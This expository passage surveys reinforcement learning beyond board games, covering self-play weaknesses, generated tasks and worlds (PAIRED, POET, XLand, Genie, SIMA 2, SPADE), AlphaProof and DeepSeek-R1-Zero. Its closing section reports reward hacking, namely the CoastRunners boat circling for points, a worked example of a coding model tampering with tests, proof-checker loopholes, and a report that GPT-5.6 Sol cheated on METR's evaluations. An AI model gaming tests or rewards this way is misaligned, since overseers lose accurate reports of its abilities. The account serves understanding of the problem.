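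Because the transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. KataGo's developer offered a more specific explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the study. Fights between large groups of stones take an enormous number of forms. Self-play explores the ordinary ones reasonably well, but ring-shaped ones are rare, so the network gets too few examples to learn from. Neither copy has learned to exploit the mistake, so neither steers the game toward those positions.

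In a zero-sum game, a program trained by self-play can have a high rating and still lose often to a very different opponent. This is consistent with the theory of such games. Idealised versions of self-play converge to an unexploitable strategy, but they require an exact best response at every step, and a trained network provides only a rough one. A rating based on games against copies and similar programs doesn't rule out such losses, because it measures only average strength against that group.

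Tseng and colleagues suggest that PSRO or DeepNash's method might find and remove such weaknesses during training. AlphaStar's exploiters did something similar, but they searched with limited resources, and DeepMind did not test whether they had missed comparable weaknesses. The computing power required is also a concern. In the nine-round defence, training the adversaries took 18 times as much as training KataGo to resist them.

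### Partners who are strangers

In a cooperative game, nobody tries to exploit the learner, but its success may depend on its partner. In the card game Hanabi, players work together to build five stacks of cards in order. Each player holds their cards facing outwards, so they can see everyone's hand except their own. On each turn, a player gives a teammate limited information about that teammate's cards, discards a card or tries to add one to a stack.

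Good players give hints a second meaning. For example, pointing out a red card might mean "play your newest card", and pointing out a blue one might mean "discard your oldest". The rules don't assign these meanings, so partners need a convention. Two copies of an agent trained together can settle on any convention that works, and they always agree on it because they share their parameters.

Suppose a team has five hints and needs to express five instructions. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways to match them, and all of them work perfectly if the players know which one is in use. If two separate training runs each settle on a matching at random, their agents will agree on an average of only one hint in five, even though each agent scores perfectly with its own copy. More self-play cannot fix this, since each agent's convention already works in every game it plays with itself.

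Sokota and colleagues built versions of Ataraxos for Hanabi with two to five players and set a new record for each. They also built one for *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third, and tested it with the same program playing both teammates. These results show that self-play can find excellent conventions within a team, but they provide little evidence of how well the program would play with a human partner who has never seen those conventions.

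Diplomacy combines this problem with competition. Seven players negotiate privately, form alliances and then move their armies at the same time, so a player needs support from rivals. The value of a move depends partly on how other people interpret it, unlike in Go, where an unusual move can be good whether or not the opponent understands it. A program cannot learn how people interpret moves by playing only against copies of itself. It could settle on expectations about when to support an ally, or what a move signals, that human players do not share. It might then misread their intentions, and they might not trust it. For their 2022 program, Meta's researchers added human data to the training and kept the program's strategy close to how people play.

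## Generating tasks and worlds for agents to learn in

Suppose a task requires 20 correct actions in a row, and only one of the ten actions available at each step is correct. An agent acting at random succeeds on average once in 10²⁰ attempts. At a billion attempts per second, its first success would take about 3,000 years, and it has no reward to learn from until then.

If the agent can instead start one step from the end, it finds the last action in about ten attempts. Starting two steps from the end, it needs about ten more to find the action before that, and so on back to the beginning. Learning the whole sequence takes about 200 attempts, provided the agent remembers what it has learned.

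Agents need a source of these easier starts. In Go, an equal opponent provides them, and in Generals.io, Straka and colleagues provided them by placing the two bases close together at first. MuZero had neither kind of help in Montezuma's Revenge and scored zero. A robot alone in a kitchen has no opponent either, so researchers have looked for ways to generate suitable tasks automatically.

### One copy sets a goal for another

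In *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017) gave one agent two policies, called Alice and Bob. Alice acts in the environment for a while and then stops. In one version, the environment resets and Bob must reach the state where Alice stopped. In the other, Bob starts from that state and must return the environment to its initial state. In the reset version, Bob's goal is always achievable because Alice has already reached it.

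Up to a scaling constant, Bob's reward is −t_B and Alice's is max(0, t_B − t_A), where t_A and t_B are the numbers of steps each takes. If Bob fails, t_B is the number of steps Alice left him. With a shared limit of 30 steps, the rewards are as follows.

| Alice's steps | Bob's attempt | t_B | Alice's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Succeeds in 5 steps | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | Succeeds in 12 steps | 12 | 7 |
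| 5 | Fails | 25 | 20 |
| 10 | Fails | 20 | 10 |

Alice earns the most reward by setting the shortest task that Bob cannot do. Once Bob learns that task, Alice no longer earns a reward for it and has to find another. In a finite, deterministic environment, this process can settle only when Bob takes the fastest route between any two states. If Bob were slow on some route, Alice could earn a reward by setting it.

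In a hallway with 25 positions, an Alice that moved at random helped Bob at first but later held Bob back, because it never set long trips. A trained Alice set longer trips as Bob improved. In a maze with a key, a door and a light switch, practice with Alice let Bob learn to reach a flag in far fewer episodes than an agent that practised only the flag task. Sukhbaatar and colleagues leave the episodes with Alice out of that comparison because they use no outside reward, but on a real robot those episodes would still take time.

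The method also works only in environments that can be reset or where the agent can undo its actions. If Alice breaks a cup, Bob can't restore it. Alice can set goals only within an existing environment.

### Rewarding a designer for regret

Another approach generates the environment itself. The simplest method, domain randomisation, places walls and goals at random, but scattered walls rarely form a maze. A second method trains a designer to make the learner fail. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) point out that such a designer can wall off the goal, so that the learner fails every time and learns nothing.

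PAIRED adds a second agent on the designer's side. The designer's reward is the *regret*, meaning the second agent's return minus the learner's. For example, an agent might earn up to 1 for reaching the goal, and less if it takes longer.

| Maze | Second agent's return | Learner's return | Designer's reward for making the learner fail | Designer's reward from regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |
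| Hard but solvable | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

A designer rewarded for the learner's failure does best by building an impossible maze. If it is instead rewarded for regret, the second agent's score minus the learner's, it does best with a maze that is hard but solvable. Regret also favours the easiest maze that the learner fails to solve. If the learner scores 0 on both a short maze and a long one, and the second agent scores 0.9 on the short maze and 0.7 on the long one, the designer gets more reward for the short maze.

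Regret compares the learner with the best possible policy. PAIRED instead compares it with a second agent that is still learning, so a solvable maze that neither agent solves scores 0, just like an impossible one. To reduce noise, Dennis and colleagues subtract the learner's average return over several attempts from the second agent's best return. They prove that the learner has the smallest possible worst-case regret if training reaches an equilibrium in which the designer and second agent jointly respond as well as possible to the learner. But they acknowledge that agents trained together may never reach an equilibrium.

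The agents then faced mazes drawn by people, with 50 trials for each method. On Labyrinth, agents trained with PAIRED succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for those trained against a designer rewarded when they failed and none for those trained on random layouts. On Maze, which was harder, PAIRED's agents succeeded in 18% of trials and the others in none. PAIRED therefore taught some navigation that carried over to new layouts, although most attempts still failed.

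### Hide-and-seek and POET

Opponents can also create tasks for each other in a world with objects they can use. In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained teams of one to three hiders against teams of one to three seekers in rooms with movable boxes and ramps. At each moment, the hiders gained a point if no seeker could see any of them and lost a point otherwise. The seekers scored the opposite. The layout changed from game to game, and the seekers had to wait at the start while the hiders prepared.

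Neither team was rewarded directly for using boxes or ramps, but over several hundred million games, each learned to use them to counter the other's strategies. The hiders built shelters from boxes, so the seekers used ramps to climb over the walls. The hiders then locked the ramps in place. Later, the seekers learned to stand on a box while moving it, which let them ride up to a shelter and look inside, and the hiders responded by locking all the boxes.

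To see whether these skills were useful elsewhere, the team gave the agents five new tasks, including counting objects and building to a plan. On three of the five, agents trained first on hide-and-seek learned faster and finished with higher scores than agents trained with either comparison method. The results were mixed even though the agents had the same body as before and the objects were similar. The researchers suspected that the agents' skills were too entangled to separate and reuse.

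Wang, Lehman and colleagues introduced POET (*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer*) in 2019. It generates obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker, varying the stumps, gaps, steps and roughness of the ground. It keeps up to 20 courses at a time, each paired with its own walker. From time to time it makes altered copies of the courses, discards any copies that are too easy or too hard for the current walkers, and tries each walker on the other courses. If a walker does better on a course than the course's own walker, it replaces that walker.

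Moving between courses helped walkers learn. One walker that had settled into a crouching gait on flat ground learned to stand up on a course with stumps, and then beat its old gait when it returned to the flat. POET also solved courses that walkers could not learn by training on them directly, or even by training on a series of steadily harder versions. The best way to learn a skill may therefore include training on tasks that don't look like steps towards it.

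Dennis and colleagues object that POET wastes computation by testing many courses and discarding them according to a hand-chosen threshold. They also note that POET's developers did not test whether the walkers do better in new environments, as the maze experiments did for PAIRED.

### XLand and AdA

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (DeepMind's Open-Ended Learning Team, 2021) varied the terrain, the goal and the other players together. Its simulator, XLand, builds 3D landscapes and states goals as combinations of simple relations, such as being near a purple cube or keeping a yellow sphere out of an opponent's sight. The final agents trained on about 3.4 million tasks, made up of 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds. During training, a filter kept tasks that the current agent found neither too easy nor too hard.

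DeepMind kept the test games and worlds out of training and added hand-written games, such as hide-and-seek and capture the flag, to the test set. The agents earned some reward on nearly every generated test task where that was possible. With half an hour of further training, they also improved on several difficult new tasks that agents starting from random parameters could not learn in that time.

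Its successor, AdA, had to work out hidden rules. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agent Team, 2023) describes tasks in which bringing two objects together may turn them into a third. The agent isn't told which pairs react, so it has to learn by experimenting. It gets several attempts at the same task and remembers the earlier ones, but its network's parameters stay fixed. The team tested it on 1,000 generated tasks that it had not trained on and on 30 written by hand. On the hand-written tasks, it improved from attempt to attempt at a pace similar to that of human players.

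AdA's simulator allows more than 10⁴⁰ tasks, so training can have covered only a tiny fraction of them. But every test used the same simulator, controls and kinds of rule as training. The results show that an agent can adapt quickly to new combinations of familiar parts, but not whether it could adapt to a task that needs an unfamiliar one, such as reading a sign.

### Worlds generated from text and images

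People had to program the simulators used by PAIRED, POET and XLand, whereas Google DeepMind's Genie models learn to generate a world frame by frame as someone moves through it. Genie 2, which Google DeepMind (2024) introduced in December 2024, learned from a large collection of videos to turn a single image into a 3D scene that a person or an agent can explore with a keyboard and mouse. Its scenes stayed consistent for at most a minute, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 2 can generate interactive 3D worlds* (2024), and most published examples lasted 10 to 20 seconds.

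Google DeepMind (2025) announced Genie 3 the following August. It generates a scene from a text description at 24 frames per second, and DeepMind said its worlds stayed consistent for "multiple minutes". Genie 4 followed on 27 October 2026. Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026), in *Genie 4*, list sound, advanced physics and natural human movement among its features. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans* reports that its scenes stay consistent for up to two minutes, double Genie 3's limit. A one-minute limit for Genie 3 is hard to reconcile with DeepMind's earlier claim, unless the figure refers to memory. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent* explains that Genie 3 used up to a minute of earlier detail to generate each frame.

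Two minutes is long enough to practise opening a door, but far too short to find a diamond in Minecraft. According to News.at's *Genie 4*, DeepMind also acknowledges that objects can change during longer sessions and that complex physics remains a research problem. Genie 3 could not reliably simulate several agents at once, which would rule out a game like hide-and-seek.

DeepMind promised an "unlimited curriculum" of simulated environments when it announced Genie 3. The model simulates how a world responds to an agent's actions, but it receives no information about the agent's goal, so it cannot determine whether the agent has succeeded. For a curriculum, something else has to choose the tasks, judge the results and decide which world should come next.

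The accuracy of the worlds is also in dispute. DeepMind says that training in more realistic environments brings agents closer to working in the physical world. TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* argues that an agent trained on wrong physics may become very good at problems that exist only in the simulation. MuZero's search similarly tended to favour plans whose value its learned model overestimated. The best test would be to train robots in generated worlds and measure whether they then do better in the real world.

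Genie 3's lead author, Jack Parker-Holder, hopes for a "Move 37 moment" for agents that act in the world, according to TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind's Genie 3* (2025). His team is more cautious about the current technology, telling heise online in *Like 2021 with LLMs* that "compared to LLMs, we are in 2021," a reference to the state of large language models the year before ChatGPT.

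### SIMA 2's practice on generated tasks

SIMA 2 is a DeepMind agent that plays 3D games from screen images, using a keyboard and mouse. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) uses pretrained models to supply the tasks and scores that a generated world lacks. One Gemini model proposes a task that looks achievable from the current state. The agent attempts it, and another Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The agent then trains on its own scored attempts.

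SIMA 2 starts as Gemini Flash-Lite, a small pretrained model for text and images, rather than learning from scratch as AlphaZero did. It learns first from recordings of people playing, then by reinforcement learning on tasks that came mostly from paid participants. Training on the recordings was essential. Without it, Flash-Lite completed 3.2% of the tasks in the training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%.

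A good starting policy removes much of the exploration problem. If an agent already chooses the right action nine times in ten, it completes a 20-step task in about one attempt in eight, because 0.9²⁰ is about 0.12. It can then improve by ordinary trial and error.

To test SIMA 2 in unfamiliar games, the team excluded Minecraft and ASKA, a Viking survival game, from its game training. The agent completed tasks in 26 of 50 Minecraft categories. People who had never played these games succeeded on their first attempts at about 19% of sampled Minecraft tasks and 32% of sampled ASKA tasks. The team warns against reading much into the comparison, since people more often ran out of time while the agent more often explored badly.

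The agent then practised in ASKA without further human demonstrations. On a fixed set of tasks, such as gathering berries or putting out a campfire, its score on every task rose over successive rounds to above 50, and some scores exceeded those of human players. People chose these tasks, so the experiment measured improvement through practice separately from task generation. The scores were the same kind of Gemini rating that training was meant to raise, so they could also rise if the agent learned to get high ratings without doing the tasks properly.

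The SIMA Team describes the full system as learning new skills "from scratch in a new environment", and reports that it also improved in worlds generated by Genie 3. But the agent already had Gemini's general knowledge and had trained on many hours of human play. It also lost some of its earlier knowledge during game training, scoring about 15% lower than the original model on a mathematics competition and nearly 20% lower on a set of hard science questions.

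### Environments written as programs

Language models can also write environments as computer programs, which can track state and compute scores exactly. In *SPADE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained one pretrained language model both to design environments and to act in them. The model writes a complete Python program that sets up a situation, responds to each action and gives the reward, then tries to solve it as the agent. In a word-guessing game, for example, the program picks a secret word, marks the letters after each guess and gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer within six turns.

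SPADE adapts PAIRED's idea of regret but needs no second agent. The designer also writes a hint for each environment, and the agent plays 16 times with the hint and 16 times without. The difference between the average rewards replaces regret. In one environment about audio settings, the agent averaged 0.65 with the hint and 0.30 without, a difference of 0.35. An environment that the agent can't solve even with the hint scores about 0, as does one it has already mastered.

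Unlike PAIRED's measure, this one lets the designer produce high regret by hiding an arbitrary fact and revealing it in the hint, which teaches the agent very little. The instructions forbid hints that give the exact answer, but Liu and colleagues describe one high-scoring hint as giving the pattern "almost outright". Regret makes up only 40% of the designer's reward. The designer gets the other 60% for environments that the agent wins about half the time, and gets it in full when the win rate is between 40% and 60%.

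The team trained three sizes of Qwen3, a family of pretrained models, and tested them on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science, coding and puzzles. The table gives average scores by number of parameters. Only the 8-billion-parameter model ran in a reasoning mode, so the scores are best compared within a column.

| Further training | 4 billion | 8 billion | 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9 | 49.8 | 50.2 |
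| Environments the model wrote beforehand | 39.9 | 51.0 | 51.4 |
| Environments written by people | 42.5 | 53.8 | 53.0 |
| SPADE | 44.1 | 55.5 | 58.3 |

The model's own environments helped little when it wrote them all in advance. SPADE, which kept writing new ones, did better than the human-written set at every model size. Its lead was largest for the 30-billion-parameter model, but part of that lead came from competition mathematics, where the human-written set lowered the model's scores by about four points and SPADE raised them by only about one. SPADE's largest gains were on puzzles, which resemble the games it generates, though its score on hard science questions also rose from 70.4 to 75.8.

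In a second experiment, the designer wrote simulated software tools and requests for the agent to carry out with them. The 30-billion-parameter model's score rose from 62.0 to 75.9 on ACEBench-Agent, a benchmark of tool use. Liu and colleagues had told the designer to write the same general type of task as the benchmarks, but hadn't shown it any of their questions. They compared their results with published results from other systems, which had used different training data and sometimes different starting models, so this experiment is weaker evidence that their method beats other ways of generating environments.

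SPADE also depends on human writing during training. Each round, the designer receives new passages from a collection of web pages, textbooks and similar documents. On a diversity measure where 1 means that every environment is different, SPADE scored 0.68 with these passages and 0.04 without them. A version that used the passages but didn't train the designer scored 0.70. The variety therefore came almost entirely from the documents. Training the designer helped keep the difficulty right.

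### How general are these task spaces?

A program can generate a huge number of tasks that differ in only a few ways. For example, a 10 × 10 grid in which each cell is either wall or floor allows 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, layouts, but none of them contains a locked door. In every system described here, people decided what could vary before the program generated anything.

| System | Starting point | What people defined | Where researchers tested transfer |
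|---|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob | Random parameters | The environment | Other tasks in the same environment |
| PAIRED | Random parameters | A grid and the objects to place on it | Hand-drawn mazes on similar grids |
| Hide-and-seek | Random parameters | The rules, objects and physics | Five tasks in the same simulator |
| POET | Random parameters | The types of obstacle | Other courses it had generated |
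| XLand and AdA | Random parameters | The objects, relations and types of rule | Held-out tasks in the same simulator |
| SIMA 2 | Gemini and human gameplay | The games, controls and instructions for setting and scoring tasks | Games left out of its game training |
| SPADE | Qwen3 | The instructions, skill categories, documents and checks | Published benchmarks |

SIMA 2 and SPADE have the best evidence of transfer beyond the space where they trained, but both began with pretrained models. Some of their breadth therefore came from human text, images and play, and the experiments do not separate how much came from this data and how much from training on generated tasks. Agents that started from random parameters give clearer evidence of what can be learned from generated tasks, but over a narrower range.

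A Python program can express any environment that a computer can simulate, so Liu and colleagues argue that SPADE escapes the limits of a hand-designed space. But the environments the model actually writes also depend on its instructions and the documents it receives, and each program has to calculate its own reward. This is easy for a word game but hard for a task like writing a persuasive report, because a program has no simple way to measure the report's quality.

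## Scoring behaviour where no rule names a winner

Many tasks fall somewhere between a word game and a persuasive report, and developers have several sources of reward to choose from.

### Five sources of reward

Suppose an agent learns to write software that books hospital appointments. Its developers could reward it in five ways, listed from most to least exact.

| Source of reward | What it checks | What it misses | Time to a result |
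|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof checker | A proof that the software can never double-book a doctor | Anything the statement leaves out (software that books nobody would pass) | Usually seconds |
| Program tests | Correct timetables for a chosen set of requests | Faults that appear with other requests | Seconds to minutes |
| Measured outcome | Waiting times once the hospital uses the software | Effects nobody measures, and other causes, such as a mild flu season | Months |
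| Learned judge | The rating that a network predicts the staff would give | Faults the network never learned to recognise | Seconds |
| Human approval | Whether the staff like the timetable | Faults the staff cannot see | Minutes to days |

The most exact reward is not always the most relevant. In hospital scheduling, a program can check exactly whether appointments are double-booked, but waiting times are closer to what the hospital wants. If each waiting-time result takes three months, a developer can revise the policy only four times a year, whereas AlphaGo Zero finished millions of games in three days. A judge model trained on ratings is fast and can score almost anything, but its scores reproduce the raters' mistakes and contain additional errors.

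Developers may also lack correct answers to check against. Yu and colleagues list several substitutes, including scores for intermediate steps, the model's own confidence, the format or length of an answer, and agreement among the model's answers. Scoring by agreement can reward a mistake that all the answers share.

### AlphaProof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The user starts with a statement and applies *tactics*, short commands that each advance the proof. For example, a proof that n² + n is even for every whole number n could use a tactic that splits the problem into two goals, one for even n and one for odd n. Lean shows which goals remain after each tactic. When none remain, a small trusted program called the kernel checks the whole argument.

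*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program modelled on AlphaZero that uses Lean as its environment. The state consists of the known facts and remaining goals, and the actions are tactics. AlphaProof loses 1 point for each tactic, so shorter proofs score higher. When a proof splits, only the longest branch counts. For example, if a proof splits into even and odd cases that need three and five more tactics, the value is −5 instead of −8. This encourages AlphaProof to split problems into parts of similar difficulty.

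Like AlphaZero's network, AlphaProof's suggests actions and estimates a value, and a tree search uses both. The search differs from AlphaZero's in three ways:

- Go has 362 possible moves, but a tactic can be any piece of text. The search therefore samples a few tactics from the network, and samples more in states that it visits often.
- After a split, every goal needs a proof, so the search concentrates on the one that looks hardest.
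- AlphaProof has no opponent to wait for, so it never commits to a move. It keeps extending one search tree until it finds a proof or uses up its budget.

A prover needs a supply of statements to prove, whereas every game of Go starts from the same empty board. People had written relatively few problems in Lean, so to train AlphaProof, DeepMind first trained a Gemini model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language. The model produced many versions of each, about 80 million statements in total. On 50 representative Olympiad problems, its translations were right 60% of the time. Mistranslations did little harm in training, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the resulting statement.

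The system that assigns these problems takes the place of an equally strong opponent. It favours statements that are new or that AlphaProof solves only some of the time, and it allows more search after failures. AlphaProof trains only on the proofs and disproofs it completes, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned from the loser's moves as well as the winner's.

Before reinforcement learning, AlphaProof's network trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of code and mathematical text. It then learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Lean's library, and these steps still made up a tenth of its data during reinforcement learning.

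When AlphaProof receives one of the hardest problems, it trains further on that problem and variants of it. A Gemini model helps generate hundreds of thousands of these variants, including simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate results. AlphaProof then runs its training loop on the variants and the original together, so it can learn from solving easier variants while it still can't solve the original.

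Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on 258 past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, and 189 from the Putnam, an American contest for undergraduates. They left out the IMO geometry problems because Lean's library did not cover that kind of geometry well.

| Method | Average computation per problem | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
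|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Training on variants let AlphaProof solve problems that the longer search had not, but the largest budget was a thousand times the 12-hour search's. With that budget, AlphaProof solved 76% of the Olympiad problems in number theory and 73% in algebra, but only 20% in combinatorics, the study of counting and arrangements.

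In July 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and the geometry program AlphaGeometry 2 had together solved four of the six problems at that year's IMO. They scored 28 points out of 42, which is silver-medal level and one point short of gold. AlphaProof solved three of the problems, including one that only five contestants solved, but it failed on both combinatorics problems.

AlphaProof had more help and time than the contestants. Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand, although the automatic translator also succeeded on the three that AlphaProof solved. Those three required an answer as well as a proof, and another Gemini model generated 500 candidate answers for each. AlphaProof quickly disproved 99% of the wrong candidates on one problem, but only 7% on another. Each final proof took two to three days of training on variants of the problem.

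Unlike AlphaZero, AlphaProof had no opponent, no short list of moves and no ready-made task, but it still had exact rules, full visibility, unlimited restarts and an exact result. Its success is therefore only weak evidence about domains that lack those four features. Even in mathematics, Lean can confirm that a proof is correct but not that the theorem was worth proving. Hubert and colleagues add that competition problems draw on a fixed library of concepts, while research also involves creating new ones.

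### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Lean cannot check solutions written in ordinary language, but a simple program can compare the final answer with a known one. Researchers call training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, used it to train the language model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The model wrote out its reasoning before answering. It earned a reward for a correct answer, or for code that ran correctly, and for following the required format. DeepSeek gave it no worked solutions during this training and did not score its reasoning.

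The training method, GRPO, has the model answer each question several times. Each answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct answers have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training makes every part of a correct answer more likely and every part of a wrong one less likely, so GRPO has the same credit assignment problem as REINFORCE. If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

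R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3 Base, a pretrained language model, so it did not learn from scratch either. Guo and colleagues' description of their method as "pure reinforcement learning" applies only to the training they added.

At the start of that training, the model answered 15.6% of questions correctly on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students. By the end it answered 77.9% correctly, or 86.7% when it took the most common of several answers. Its solutions also became much longer. It checked its work and tried other approaches more often, although the training did not directly reward either.

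The reward also did not measure readability, and R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to follow and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the full DeepSeek-R1 model, the team first trained it on thousands of readable examples before reinforcement learning. In an early version, this lowered the AIME score to 59.0%, but later training raised it again.

DeepSeek added a reward model trained on human preferences only in the last stage of R1's training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey later updated to cover R1, argues that this was feasible only because the earlier stages had established the model's reasoning. The last stage raised the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of user preferences, from 62.1 to 87.6, but raised the AIME score only from 78.1% to 79.8%.

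### New abilities or more reliable ones?

R1-Zero may have learned to solve new problems or become more reliable on ones it could already solve occasionally. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these possibilities for similar models using *pass@k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

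To estimate it, they let the model make n attempts at each problem, of which c are correct. The chance that k of those attempts, picked at random, include at least one correct answer is

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With two correct answers in eight, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@2 is 1 − 15/28, or about 0.46. Averaging over all the problems gives the model's score.

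Suppose that before reinforcement learning, a base model solves problem A in 10% of its attempts and problem B in 2%. Training raises A to 90% but lowers B to zero, so average pass@1 rises from 6% to 45%. With 128 attempts, however, the base model almost always solves A and has a 92% chance of solving B, so its average pass@128 is 96%, while the trained model's is 50%. If training had taught the model to solve new problems without losing old ones, the trained model would have stayed ahead even with many attempts.

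Yue and colleagues found this kind of reversal in mathematics, coding and problems that include images. The table shows results for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, on competition problems it had not trained on.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 30 AIME problems from 2024, the base model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. But when the team compared six training algorithms on the problems in the table, three matched the base model on pass@256 or scored very slightly above it.

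Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what this kind of training can achieve. They contrasted it with AlphaGo Zero, which kept improving from random play. Language has so many possible actions that a model needs pretraining to find any reward, but pretraining also keeps it close to solutions it already tends to produce. Imitating a stronger model did raise pass@k at every k they tested.

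One objection is that many attempts give a model many chances to guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of hitting the right answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt only if its reasoning is also correct. It reports that trained models then do better at every k, though checking reasoning is less exact than comparing answers.

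Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection. They read the base model's solutions to the hardest AIME problems it had solved. They left out one ambiguous case, and five of the remaining six problems had at least one solution with valid reasoning. They found the same reversal in coding, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test. Guessing therefore cannot explain the whole result.

Another objection is that the experiments covered too few tasks and trained for too short a time. ProRL ("prolonged reinforcement learning") is the best-known project on this side. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) summarises the argument that the reversal appears only in areas where the base model is already well trained, and that reinforcement learning can add much more elsewhere. But its own conclusion is closer to that of Yue and colleagues, who left open whether much longer training would eventually overtake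 the base model.

Later experiments tested whether models can learn to combine skills they already have. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes a study by Yuan and colleagues in which models first learned functions such as f and g separately. Reinforcement learning then helped them compute f(g(x)), which their earlier training had excluded. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a conflicting result. Reinforcement learning taught its model to solve chains of three to five problems if the model had first seen examples that chained two. Without those examples, reinforcement learning did not help, even though the model could solve the individual parts.

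The choice of training tasks also matters. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined existing problems into pairs and tested models on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 69% after training on pairs, compared with 40% after training on the original problems. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly found that practising skills one at a time did little to improve performance on tasks that required switching between them.

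*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that greater reliability can amount to a new ability. Suppose a problem needs 30 correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time solves it about once in 44,000 attempts, so its pass@256 is only 0.6%. If training raises per-step accuracy to 95% without teaching the model any new kind of step, it solves the problem in 21% of attempts.

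The two sides therefore disagree partly about how many failed attempts show that a model lacks an ability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that, with enough attempts, even random text would contain the right answer.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that problems the model never solves during training need outside structure, such as a series of easier tasks. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) adds that some problems remain unlearned even when the model occasionally solves them and is rewarded.

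AlphaProof is evidence that reinforcement learning can achieve more with more support. By the end of its main training, it solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with 300 search simulations each. Earlier versions could not match this even with vastly more search, which is similar to allowing extra attempts in pass@k. Tree search, problems matched to its progress and a great deal of computation may all have contributed. Yue and colleagues showed a limit of common training methods in early 2025, but they did not show that every form of reinforcement learning has it.

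### Reward hacking

An agent is *reward hacking* when it gets a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. A well-known early example is an agent that OpenAI trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners and described in 2016. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and OpenAI had assumed that a high score would reflect finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it circled and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats and never finished, but it scored about 20% higher than human players on average.

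Training can make a rare exploit common. Suppose a coding model tampers with the tests in 1% of its attempts and always passes when it does, while its honest attempts pass 10% of the time. If each pass earns a reward of 1, tampering earns an average of 1 and honest work earns 0.1, so training will favour tampering. The recorded success rate will rise even if the model gets no better at programming.

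Exact verifiers can have loopholes too. AlphaProof's version of Lean used placeholders that let it treat unfinished goals as proved while it worked on others. A placeholder left in a finished proof could have let it "prove" anything, so Hubert and colleagues ran a separate final check on every proof and confirmed that it relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. They also had to correct problems in a public benchmark whose assumptions contradicted each other. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so Lean would have accepted a proof of whatever those problems stated.

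Learned judges are harder to secure because nobody can list all their errors in advance. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) notes that fixed rules do not scale to complex tasks, and that both hand-designed rewards and learned judges tend to be vulnerable to reward hacking.

The same kind of behaviour can also make a finished model hard to evaluate. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a task takes people when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

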